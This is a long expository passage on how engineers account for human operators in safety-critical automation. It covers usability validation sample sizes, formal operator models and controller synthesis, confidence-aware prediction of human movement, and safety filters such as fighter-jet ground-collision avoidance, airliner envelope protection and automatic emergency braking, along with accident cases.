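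Under the standard, a manufacturer first identifies situations in which a use error could cause harm. It tests early designs with users, fixes the problems it finds, and then evaluates the finished interface. The FDA calls this last step human-factors validation. In its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, the agency asks manufacturers to have representative users perform every critical task in realistic conditions and without help. A critical task is one where a mistake could cause serious harm. Observers record errors and near misses, then ask the participants what happened. There is no pass mark, but the manufacturer has to explain each error and show why it can't reasonably reduce the remaining risk further.

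The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. For a surgical robot, surgeons and bedside assistants would be separate groups. The FDA supports this number by citing Laura Faulkner's *Beyond the Five-User Assumption* (2003), in which 60 people tried a web-based timesheet. Faulkner repeatedly drew random samples of these users and counted how many of the known problems each sample had encountered. Samples of five found 85% on average but sometimes only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%.

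Those percentages apply to the problems that 60 users had with a timesheet, and most of those problems were probably common. If a proportion p of surgeons would make a particular error during the test, the chance that at least one of 15 surgeons makes it is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵.

| Surgeons who would make the error | Chance that a test with 15 reveals it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
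| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |

A test with fifteen surgeons is enough to reveal a badly placed pedal, but it will usually miss an error that one surgeon in a hundred makes. Such rare errors matter because surgeons worldwide now perform more than two million robotic operations a year.

A manufacturer can make the test more informative by staging rare events, such as shifting the bone tracker without telling the surgeon or making the robot choose the wrong duct. All 15 participants then face a situation most would never meet in practice. Boeing's simulator trials lacked this realism because they left out the faulty sensor and its alarms. But even if all 15 surgeons catch the staged fault, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with 18% of surgeons missing it. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% would miss it, the manufacturer would need to test about 300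 surgeons, and all of them would have to catch it.

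## Putting a model of the person into the proof

A proof can cover rare behaviour that a usability test with 15 surgeons would probably miss, but only if its model of the operator includes that behaviour. So the designer has to describe the operator in a form that a program can search, and decide how much human behaviour to include.

### Ways to model an operator

A task model breaks an activity into smaller activities and then single actions, with rules about their order. For a runaway stabiliser on a 737, the actions would include trimming against the movement, using the cutout switches and then trimming by hand. A model checker can combine the task model with a model of the aircraft and search for a sequence that leads to an unsafe state. As Askarpour notes in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020), a task model normally describes an operator who does the job correctly,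 and engineers can rarely reuse it for a different job.

Combining models takes a lot of computation because the numbers of states multiply. A task with 20 stages and a machine with 10,000 states can have up to 200,000 states together, and a second operator with 20 stages raises the limit to 4 million. This "state-space explosion" is the main reason engineers keep their models of people small.

Analysts can add mistakes to a task model from a list of error types. Erik Hollnagel's list has eight simple types: the operator may repeat an action, leave it out, do it too early, do it too late, swap it with another, replace it, insert an extra action from elsewhere in the task, or insert an unrelated one. If each step of a ten-step procedure can go wrong in eight ways, there are 80 versions of the procedure with one error, 2,880 with two and 61,440 with three. Askarpour reports that adding the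 error types by hand produces too many false results, and suggests giving each type a probability.

Hollnagel's types describe what an error looks like, so the analyst has to put each one into the model. According to the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, a cognitive model can produce errors by itself because it represents their causes. ACT-R, one of the best known, is a program that simulates perception, memory and action in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. In each cycle it compares what the simulated person perceives and remembers with a set of if-then rules and applies one, such as "if the gap to the car ahead is shrinking, ease off the accelerator". Settings for forgetting and random noise make one simulated person differ from another.

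Verification tools can't read ACT-R models directly, so someone has to translate and simplify them. Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe one group's translation into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The translation was precise, but current synthesis programs do not appear able to handle a full ACT-R model in this form.

Probabilistic models attach a likelihood to each behaviour, so an engineer can ask how often an error leads to harm as well as whether it can. Askarpour gives the example of a dangerous action that a worker takes far less often than once in 100,000 times. A company might decide not to pay for an expensive safeguard against it. But the company would need about 300,000 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The available data are also often too coarse. Position data from phones and cameras can show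 a worker crossing a room but not handing a part to a robot's gripper.

Engineers can also learn a model from examples. Sadigh learns a driver's reward function from recorded driving or by asking people which of two manoeuvres they prefer. This formula scores how desirable the driver finds each outcome, and the model predicts that the driver will do roughly what scores best. Since the learned formula may be wrong, she also varies it and checks whether the whole system stays safe. Computation also limits this approach. A full game in which driver and car each anticipate the other is intractable for continuous movements. This is one reason her car chooses a path first and the modelled driver only responds.

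### Synthesis as a game

Model checking examines an existing design. Synthesis starts from the requirements and constructs a controller that meets them, if one exists. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) ranks synthesis as more exhaustive than verification, monitoring during operation or testing. Synthesis also takes the most computation of the four and needs the coarsest model.

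Researchers treat synthesis as a game between two players. One player is the automation, which chooses actions such as alerting or braking. The other player chooses everything the automation doesn't control, including what the operator does. The automation wins if the system never reaches an unsafe state. It has a winning strategy if it can win against every move the model allows the other player.

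A program can look for this strategy by working backwards from the unsafe states. It marks those states as lost, then repeatedly marks every state from which the other player can force the system into a lost state, until it finds no more. If the starting state is still unmarked, the automation can win by always choosing an action that keeps the system in an unmarked state.

In the braking example, the car must be braking at full force within 2.5 seconds of the stopped vehicle coming into view. Whether the automation can guarantee this depends on its own actions and on the model of the driver.

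| What the automation can do | What the model allows the driver to do | Winning strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Ignore the alert | None |
| Alert | Take up to 1.5 s after the alert to brake fully | Alert less than 1 s after the vehicle comes into view |
| Alert or brake | Anything except cancel the automatic braking | Brake within 2.5 s |

### Warning the driver T steps ahead

*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) applies synthesis to a car that mostly drives itself and asks the driver to take over when necessary. It starts with requirements that no fully automatic controller can meet. Synthesis treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment, so in this case the environment has a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy, which contains the moves that lead to a failure. The method uses these moves to work out when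 to warn the driver.

The system has three components. An automatic controller drives the car, a human operator can take over at any time, and an advisory controller decides when to request a takeover. Four criteria apply to the whole:

- Monitoring: the advisory controller must base its warnings on what has happened so far, not on predictions.
- Minimally intervening: it should call on the driver only when necessary, taking into account how likely a failure is and how much work a takeover causes.
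- Prescient: it must warn the driver at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T represents the driver's response time.
- Conditionally correct: the automatic controller must drive safely until the warning and for T − 1 steps after it.

To meet these criteria, a program represents the counterstrategy as a graph, in which each node is a situation and each edge is a move by the surrounding traffic. It removes all situations fewer than T steps from a failure, because a warning there would come too late. It then finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that cuts every remaining route from the start towards a failure. Edges farther from a failure have higher weights, because warning the driver that early would mean a longer time in control, and the danger might never develop. The advisory controller warns the driver when one of the chosen moves occurs.

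The main example takes place on a two-lane road divided into squares. Car A has to keep car B in sight and can see two squares ahead if nothing blocks its view. At each step, cars A and C can move up to two squares and car B can move one. Car B starts directly in front of car A, and car C starts in the other lane, one square behind car A. Car C can overtake and cut in behind car B, which hides car B from car A, and no automatic controller in car A can rule this out.

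With T = 1, the program found three opening moves by cars B and C that should trigger a warning. In one, car B moves forward one square and car C moves forward two. If none of the three happens, the automatic controller is certain to meet its requirements.

This guarantee would fail for a slower driver. After that opening move, car C can force a failure at the next step, so a dangerous situation is only one step from the start. A driver who needs two steps' warning would have to be warned before any car had moved. The theorem rules out such cases by assuming that every dangerous situation is at least T steps from the start.

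Li, Sadigh and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds from a 1982 source. With half-second steps, T = 5 covers 2.5 seconds. Drivers who take over from automation need longer. On the illustrative curve used earlier, covering 99% of them takes 7.7 seconds, which would require T = 16.

However large T is, the proof assumes that the driver takes over in time. It also does not restrict what the driver does next, since the modelled car then carries out any command the driver gives. The theorem would still hold if the driver took over promptly and steered into car C. It would also hold if the driver slept through the warning, because the automatic controller has to stay safe for only T − 1 steps. The theorem does establish that the warning comes early enough for a driver with response time T, provided that the car's sensors detect the other cars' moves. This is useful because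 even an attentive driver cannot respond in time to a late warning.

### A simulated driver in the game

Li, Sadigh and colleagues considered it unsafe to let automation override the driver, because the environment is hard to model fully. Hajnorouzi and colleagues do allow overrides, and they include a model of how the driver behaves the rest of the time.

They adapted an ACT-R driver model that others had validated. The simulated driver follows another car on a single-lane road and watches the time headway (thw), which is the gap divided by the driver's own speed. At each step the driver changes the acceleration by

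Δa = k₁·Δthw + k₂·(thw − thw_follow)·Δt.

The first term is the driver's response to a change in headway, and the second moves the headway towards the driver's preferred value, thw_follow. The constants k₁ and k₂ set the strength of each term.

To get a model small enough for synthesis, they used active automata learning. A learning program fed sequences of headways, sorted into four levels, to the simulated driver and recorded which rules fired and the driver's acceleration. It treated two histories as the same state if the driver responded identically to whatever came next. It then ran random sequences through both the learned state machine and the simulated driver, and corrected the machine wherever their responses differed. The final machine had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level.

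The automation has three modes. In Nominal mode it passes on the driver's acceleration unchanged. In Advisory mode it prompts the driver to check the headway again. In Intervention mode it overrides the driver and keeps the acceleration between −3 and −1, so that the car brakes. It selects the mode by predicting the headway and the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) one or two steps ahead. The example thresholds are 1.5 seconds of headway and 2 seconds to collision. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m behind another travelling at 25 m/s, its headway of 1.3 seconds is too short, although a collision is still 8 seconds away.

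The model combines the learned driver, the two cars, sensor errors and the three modes in UPPAAL, a model checker that can also solve games. The synthesised strategy guarantees that the following car never passes the leader before it reaches its destination.

This guarantee covers very little human variation. The learned machine is deterministic, so it always responds to the same series of headways in the same way. "Any admissible human behaviour" therefore means one simulated driver's single response to each series. The lead car also follows a fixed motion profile, so most of the uncertainty left in the game comes from the sensors. ACT-R can represent differences between drivers, but the learning step removed them. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest using probabilistic or non-deterministic learning instead, and acknowledge that the method still needs tests with real people.

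In their framework, engineers check the learned machine by running the finished controller with the full ACT-R driver. They use any failure to refine the machine and synthesise a new strategy. This could expose behaviour that the 13 states leave out, but the researchers did not run this loop in the case study.

The safety property is weak too. It compares the positions of the two cars without any car length or minimum gap, so a follower one centimetre behind the leader counts as safe. The thresholds would also not be enough for the stopped vehicle in the braking example. At 30 m/s, a car 2 seconds from a collision has 60 m left, but it needs 75 m to stop at 6 m/s². If the accelerations in the case study are in m/s², the automation's hardest braking would need 150 m. The case study did not include a stopped vehicle, but the BlueCruise crashes show that this case matters.

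An excerpt from the simulation also makes it unclear whether the simulated controller follows the strategy that UPPAAL proved safe. Three of the excerpt's seven rows are marked Nominal throughout, so the car should apply the acceleration that the driver chose. In two of those rows, the car applied +1 although the driver chose −2 in one and 0 in the other. In the first case, the car sped up when the driver wanted to slow down. The cause might be a delay between choosing and applying an acceleration, or an error in the table, but the researchers do not explain it.

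### Predictions that become less certain

The 13-state driver model stays the same however the real driver behaves. A robot can instead compare its model of a person with what that person is doing, and widen its predictions when the model performs badly. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) develops such a method for a small quadcopter flying in a room where someone is walking.

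The robot's model assumes that the person is heading for a known goal and prefers a short route. It gives each possible step u a score Q(u), which is the length of the step plus the distance left afterwards, with a minus sign in front. The predicted probability of a step is

P(u) = e^(βQ(u)) / Σ e^(βQ(u′)),

where the sum runs over all possible steps u′. If β is large, the person will almost certainly take the best step. If β is zero, all steps are equally likely.

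Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient. Fisac and colleagues call it model confidence, because a person can be rational and still depart from the model. Someone who walks around spilled coffee has a good reason, but a robot whose model leaves out the spill will predict the wrong path.

The robot starts with a probability for each of several values of β. After each observed step, it multiplies each value's probability by how likely the step was under that value, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

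In a simplified example, the person is 4 m from the goal and can step 1 m forward, back, left or right. The robot considers only β = 3 and β = 0, and starts out 90% confident in β = 3. If β = 3, the person has a 93% chance of stepping forward and a 3.2% chance of stepping left. If β = 0, each direction has a 25% chance. When the person steps left, the new weights are 0.9 × 0.032 = 0.029 for β = 3 and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for β = 0, so the robot's confidence in β = 3 falls to 0.029 / (0.029 + 0.025), or about 54%.

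| Observed so far | Probability of β = 3 | Predicted chance that the next step is to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 90% | 5% |
| One step left | 54% | 13% |
| Two steps left | 8% | 23% |

After two unexpected steps, the robot has almost stopped relying on the goal and has to keep clear of a much larger area. The actual method uses about ten values of β. It also gives older observations less weight, so confidence can recover when the person becomes predictable again.

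The planner accepts a path only if the predicted probability of a collision is below a threshold, which was 1% in the demonstration. It also allows for the farthest that wind and the quadcopter's own dynamics could push the quadcopter off the path. Over 100 independent flights that each carried the full 1% risk, the quadcopter would have a 63% chance of at least one collision.

Even with β = 0, the model assumes that the person walks at about 1 m/s or stands still, so it does not cover someone who runs. It also assumes that the person does not react to the robot. The second assumption is cautious if people tend to move out of the way, but not if a child tries to catch the quadcopter.

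The method works only if the system can detect early enough that the person is not behaving as the model predicts. A walker's change of direction is detectable from the first step. But in the test-track experiment described earlier, some drivers watched a stationary object and never braked. They behaved like attentive drivers until braking was due, so a car monitoring them this way would not have lowered its confidence in the model before that point.

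The time needed to compute such predictions grows with the product of the numbers of time steps, values of β, possible goals and possible actions, so earlier robots had to move slowly and could handle two people at most. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) instead samples many possible futures at random on a graphics processor. This is about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, and it updates the predictions 125 times a second.

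Sampling can miss rare behaviour. If a movement has a 0.1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 samples will include it. The route planner that Lu and colleagues describe also tolerates a higher risk of collision than the quadcopter's, because it adds a collision penalty only where the predicted probability of a collision is 10% or more.

A stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate, so predictions made with 90% confidence should be right nine times out of ten. In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) studied software that predicts a person's next everyday action so that an assistive device can help with it, and found that the raw confidence figures were often inaccurate. A correction applied after training reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by about a factor of ten without affecting accuracy itself. The device then acts only when its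 confidence is high and otherwise holds back. Holding back is safe when a device helps someone lift a cup, but it may not be when the device keeps them from falling.

### What a broader model costs

Allowing the modelled person more possible behaviours never makes the game easier for the automation to win. A strategy that wins against one model also wins against any narrower model, but may fail against a broader one. This is because narrowing the model only removes some of the other player's moves, while broadening it adds moves. Broadening the model makes the guarantee more credible but harder to obtain, and eventually the automation may have no winning strategy.

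This happens quickly in the quadcopter's room, which is 3.66 m square. If the quadcopter assumed only that the person walks at up to 1 m/s, it would have to allow for someone in the middle reaching any corner within 2.6 seconds. The quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 m/s, so it can cover at most about 65 cm in that time. Nobody could guarantee that a flight across the room would be safe. Predicting where the person is going makes the flight possible, but the guarantee then depends on those predictions.

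The same choice arises in other systems. In the ACAS X proof, allowing for a longer delay before pilots respond shrinks the region in which an advisory is safe. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a car joining a motorway. The safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but that isn't reasonable on a busy road.

Broader models also take more computation. A designer who is unsure how a person or vehicle moves can use a whole family of models and calculate every position any of them could reach. Das and Ornik (2026) argue in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* that this can be too slow and too cautious for a robot that replans often. They calculate only how far the other party could move in one direction, such as towards the robot, using the single model that reaches nearly the farthest. In their test, this was about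 three times faster than using the whole family, and the result was within 5% of the whole family's in the directions they reported. Since one model cannot reach farther than the whole family, any error makes the predicted reach too short, so a guarantee would need an added margin.

Fitting a narrow model to each person avoids the need for a very broad one. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that robots of the same type can reasonably share a model, while there is no "typical" human. But people also change, becoming less cautious as they get used to a machine, as the Volvo drivers did within a month. A personal model that is accurate when the driver first uses the car may therefore be wrong a few weeks later, so the manufacturer would have to keep checking it.

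### Recording and checking the assumptions

An assumption has to be precise before anyone can check it. In their survey of 423 assumptions, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin excluded statements that nothing could prove false, such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably". "The driver supervises the system" is also impossible to disprove unless someone defines supervision. "The driver brakes fully within 1.5 seconds of an alert" is precise enough to check, because the car can record the alert and the braking.

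Engineers can connect such records to an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) adds machine-readable labels to the argument. The labels identify the assumptions that monitors check during operation and the claims that a violation would affect. For example, if recordings showed that many drivers took 4 seconds to brake, software could find every claim that relied on 1.5 seconds, and engineers could verify only those claims again.

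*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes deriving monitors and operating limits from properties engineers have verified. Foundation models, the large AI models behind chatbots, might draft the monitoring rules from requirements and counterexamples. An engineer would still need to check each draft, because a badly written rule could miss the violation it was meant to detect.

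If a guarantee assumes that the driver responds within T steps, a monitor can't confirm a violation until those T steps have passed. By then, the automatic controller designed by Li, Sadigh and colleagues is no longer guaranteed to be safe. The designer could watch for earlier signs, such as a driver whose hands have not returned to the wheel, but these are less reliable. If the designer doesn't rely on them, the automation needs a safe action it can still take when the deadline passes, such as braking fully by itself.

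## Automatic protection that does not wait for the operator

A safety filter always keeps a safe action in reserve and substitutes it for the operator's command only when that command would lead to an unsafe state. The designer has to know the last moment at which the automation can still keep the system safe, but doesn't have to predict what the operator will do.

### How a safety filter decides

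The filter sits between the operator and the machine and repeats the same steps many times a second. It measures the machine's state and predicts where the operator's current command would take it in the next instant. It then checks whether a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, would still work from there. If so, the filter passes the command on; otherwise, it carries out the manoeuvre.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the check with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The filter therefore has to keep the car within the smaller set of states from which it can still stop. The backup also has to end in a state the machine can maintain. A car can stand still, but an aeroplane can't, so its backup might end with it circling at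 constant height.

In the braking example, the car is in the safe set as long as

h = d − v·τ − v²/2a ≥ 0.

Here d is the distance to the stopped vehicle, v is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration they can produce. The margin h is the distance left over if the car starts braking now. At 30 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 9 + 75 = 84 m to stop. The stopped vehicle comes into view at 150 m, so the driver has 66 m, or 2.2 s, to brake, steer or do nothing before the filter brakes at 84 m.

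An engineer can prove that the car never leaves the safe set by examining only the set's edge, where h is zero. There, the filter's action must stop h from falling further. Full braking does this because it shortens the stopping distance at least as fast as the gap closes.

A filter that waits for the edge and then brakes fully is abrupt. A control barrier function applies a stricter condition that makes the intervention gradual:

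dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. The constant α sets how late the filter begins to act. With α = 1 per second, and ignoring the delay, a car at 30 m/s has to brake at least this hard:

| Distance to the stopped vehicle | Margin h | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 105 m or more | 30 m or more | None |
| 90 m | 15 m | 3 m/s² |
| 75 m | 0 | 6 m/s² |

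A driver who is already braking harder than the minimum notices nothing. The drawback of the gentler intervention is that the filter starts restricting the driver 30 m earlier than necessary.

### Finding the edge

The car's safe set can be written in one line, but most machines' safe sets are harder to work out. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes reachability analysis, which calculates the safe set in advance on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, the grid for a car described by distance and speed has 10,000 points. The grid for an aircraft model with eight variables has 10¹⁶, which is far too many to compute.

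Many filters therefore simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state while the machine is running, and check whether the manoeuvre stays safe to the end. This takes much less computation, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise and errors in the model the further ahead the filter simulates.

The calculation can also allow for disturbances. In *Reachability-based Human-in-the-Loop Control with Uncertain Specifications*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues had a remote operator park a vehicle in either of two spaces. Their safe set contains only states from which some command keeps the vehicle safe under every disturbance within a stated limit. The software passes on the operator's command unless that command would make it impossible to park in either space. In that case, the software corrects the command using a guess about which space the operator prefers.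 A wrong guess may annoy the operator, but it doesn't make the vehicle unsafe. This approach requires no assumptions about how the operator makes decisions, unlike proofs that contain a model of the person.

### What the guarantee still assumes

The filter needs to know how hard the car can brake. On a wet road the 84 m is no longer enough:

| Deceleration the road allows | Distance at which the filter must brake | Time the driver is free to act |
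|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 84 m | 2.2 s |
| 4 m/s² | 121.5 m | 0.95 s |
| 3 m/s² | 159 m | None |

At 3 m/s² the guarantee fails, because the filter would have to brake 9 m before the stopped vehicle comes into view. Braking at first sight would still cut the impact speed from 108 km/h to about 26 km/h, so a filter can be worth having even where it can't guarantee safety.

A filter that mistakes a wet road for a dry one does much worse. If it waits until 84 m and the road allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 62 km/h. The designer could avoid this by always assuming a wet road, but the filter would then take over from drivers on dry roads more than a second earlier than necessary.

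The sensors also have to detect the vehicle at 150 m. A filter that doesn't recognise an obstacle in time, as in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, calculates a large safety margin and does not intervene.

Finally, the protection works only if the driver does not override the filter. UN Regulation 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in cars, requires manufacturers to let the driver interrupt the braking, so a driver who floors the accelerator, as in Katy, may cancel the protection. The protection still depends on an assumption about the driver, though a much weaker one than "the driver brakes within 2.5 seconds".

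### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told the pilot to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio three times to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent, the jet would have fallen 3,000 feet in a little over three seconds.

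Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery now. It compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. A computer could often find a better path, but engineers can verify a single manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognise it from their own training.

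The designers ranked their requirements in an order that may seem backwards:

1. *Do no harm.* The recovery must not injure the pilot or leave the aircraft uncontrollable. It must not start during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed or when a supporting system has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must stay out of landings, and the pilot must be able to choose the level of protection or switch the system off.
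3. *Prevent collisions.*

This order makes sense because a pilot almost never needs the system. Suppose an emergency occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and a false recovery once in 10,000. Pilots would then experience ten false recoveries for every real one. Hobbs and colleagues report that, during development, one pilot indicated that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

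To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left before an immediate recovery would have been too late to clear the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the recovery doesn't count as a nuisance. Pilots who fly very low can choose a mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

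The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots (*Auto GCAS*). Neither organisation dates its figure. Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life, DefenceTalk reported, so it has already saved more people than forecast. AFRL also states that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The 98% figure describes the system's expected capability, not a measured reduction in deaths.

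In December 2025 a pilot in Taiwan lost consciousness in an F-16V that did not yet have Auto GCAS, and the jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. He survived because he woke up after several radio calls from another pilot, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Taiwan planned to start installing the system in July 2026 and finish by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). The F-35 has had it since 2019. Israel plans to fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

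Airlines have reduced collisions with terrain using warnings alone. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, credits terrain warning systems with a 98% fall in these airline accidents over two decades. An airliner has two pilots, and neither is likely to black out in a turn, so one of them can nearly always respond. The same warnings have worked less well outside the airlines. NBAA counts 38 turbine aircraft in such accidents from 2017 to 2025, with 114 deaths, and is surveying operators about how pilots comply with the warnings.

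### Sharing control at the edge

Auto GCAS takes control completely for a few seconds. A newer filter called Guardrails takes it gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. It blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

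Far from any limit, h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, λ is one and only the backup command is used. This avoids the earlier problem of two safe commands averaging to an unsafe one, because the backup command fully replaces the blend before the blend can cause harm.

The backup was a level 180° turn. The pilot tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling, cross a virtual fence, and pull more than the 4 g allowed. Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the fence, but exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds to a command. The model also treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and assumes zero angle of attack, so the proof covers the real aircraft only approximately.

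When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down because influence shifted back and forth between the pilot and the filter. A stronger filter would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) criticises an earlier filter of this type for the same omission. That filter kept aircraft apart and out of forbidden airspace but did nothing to prevent a stall, so it did not meet the "do no harm" requirement.

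### Envelope protection in airliners

Flight-envelope protection, described earlier for Airbus aircraft, filters the pilot's commands throughout a flight to keep the aircraft within limits of speed, bank and angle of attack. An aircraft within those limits can still fly into the ground, which Auto GCAS is designed to prevent.

The benefit of automatic protection is clearest when pilots need to fly close to a limit. In January 2009 the crew of US Airways flight 1549 landed an A320 on the Hudson River after birds disabled both engines, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB concluded in its 2010 report that envelope protection had let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. It also noted that the software can weaken a pilot's pitch commands while this protection is active, and in the last seconds the nose rose less than the captain commanded.

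Airbus's accident statistics show fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight for airliners with this protection than for the previous generation. But the protected airliners are also newer, with better displays and engines, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the protection.

### Automatic emergency braking

Cars provide better evidence, because millions are on the road both with and without automatic emergency braking. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared their crash rates in *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (2017). Cars that only warned the driver hit the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither system. For cars that also braked automatically, the reduction was 50%, so much of the benefit came from not waiting for the driver.

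PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, found in 2025 that automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023. It reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 9%. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found 27% fewer crashes with pedestrians overall, but no measurable benefit on dark roads without street lighting.

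A system that prevents half of these crashes is valuable but does not guarantee safety. One reason is that a driver can often steer around an obstacle long after it is too late to stop. Moving 2.5 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes one second, during which the car travels 30 m at the speed in the braking example. If the filter brakes at 84 m, it may interrupt a driver who was about to change lanes. If it waits until 30 m, when steering is no longer an option either, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 92 km/h. The timing is easier to set for Auto GCAS, because a pilot heading for the ground has to pull up in any case.

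Sensors create a similar conflict, because a system that brakes on weaker evidence will prevent more crashes but also brake more often for bridges and shadows. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking by Honda's system, and by 2024 it covered about three million CR-Vs and Accords. Honda suggested that some drivers who complained had misunderstood how the system works. Complaints, like the reports on surgical robots, can't establish how often a problem occurs.

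NHTSA's rule on automatic emergency braking, as issued in 2024, requires new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It also includes two tests for false activations, in which the car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. Passing these tests rules out two known causes of false braking, but it can't show that false braking is rare in ordinary traffic.

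### When the filter has bad data

A filter that can overrule the operator can also create a hazard, as both MCAS and envelope protection have done. On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight-control computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and twice pushed the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011) traced the nose-down commands to software that could not handle one particular pattern of spikes. The bureau knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340.

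Designers reply that a filter should check its own data and switch off when the data look wrong. Auto GCAS monitors the systems it depends on so that a failed navigation unit, for instance, doesn't make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors. These checks make false interventions rarer, but they also remove the protection when something else has already failed, which is how Air France 447 lost its stall protection.

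The same limit may apply to the loss of a Taiwanese F-16V, which did not have Auto GCAS and disappeared at sea in January 2026. The air force has said a computer failure could have been the cause. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and can't work if that computer fails. If the mission computer did fail and the instructor is right, Auto GCAS might not have saved the pilot.

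The case for a filter therefore depends on how many accidents it prevents compared with how many it causes. Auto GCAS and automatic braking do well by this measure, while MCAS did very badly.

### Surprise and reliance

A sudden automatic intervention could startle the operator into a wrong reaction. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Annemarie Landman and colleagues showed that airline pilots in a simulator followed the stall-recovery procedure less well when the stall was unexpected. The stall caused the surprise in their experiment, but an unexpected movement by the automation might have a similar effect.

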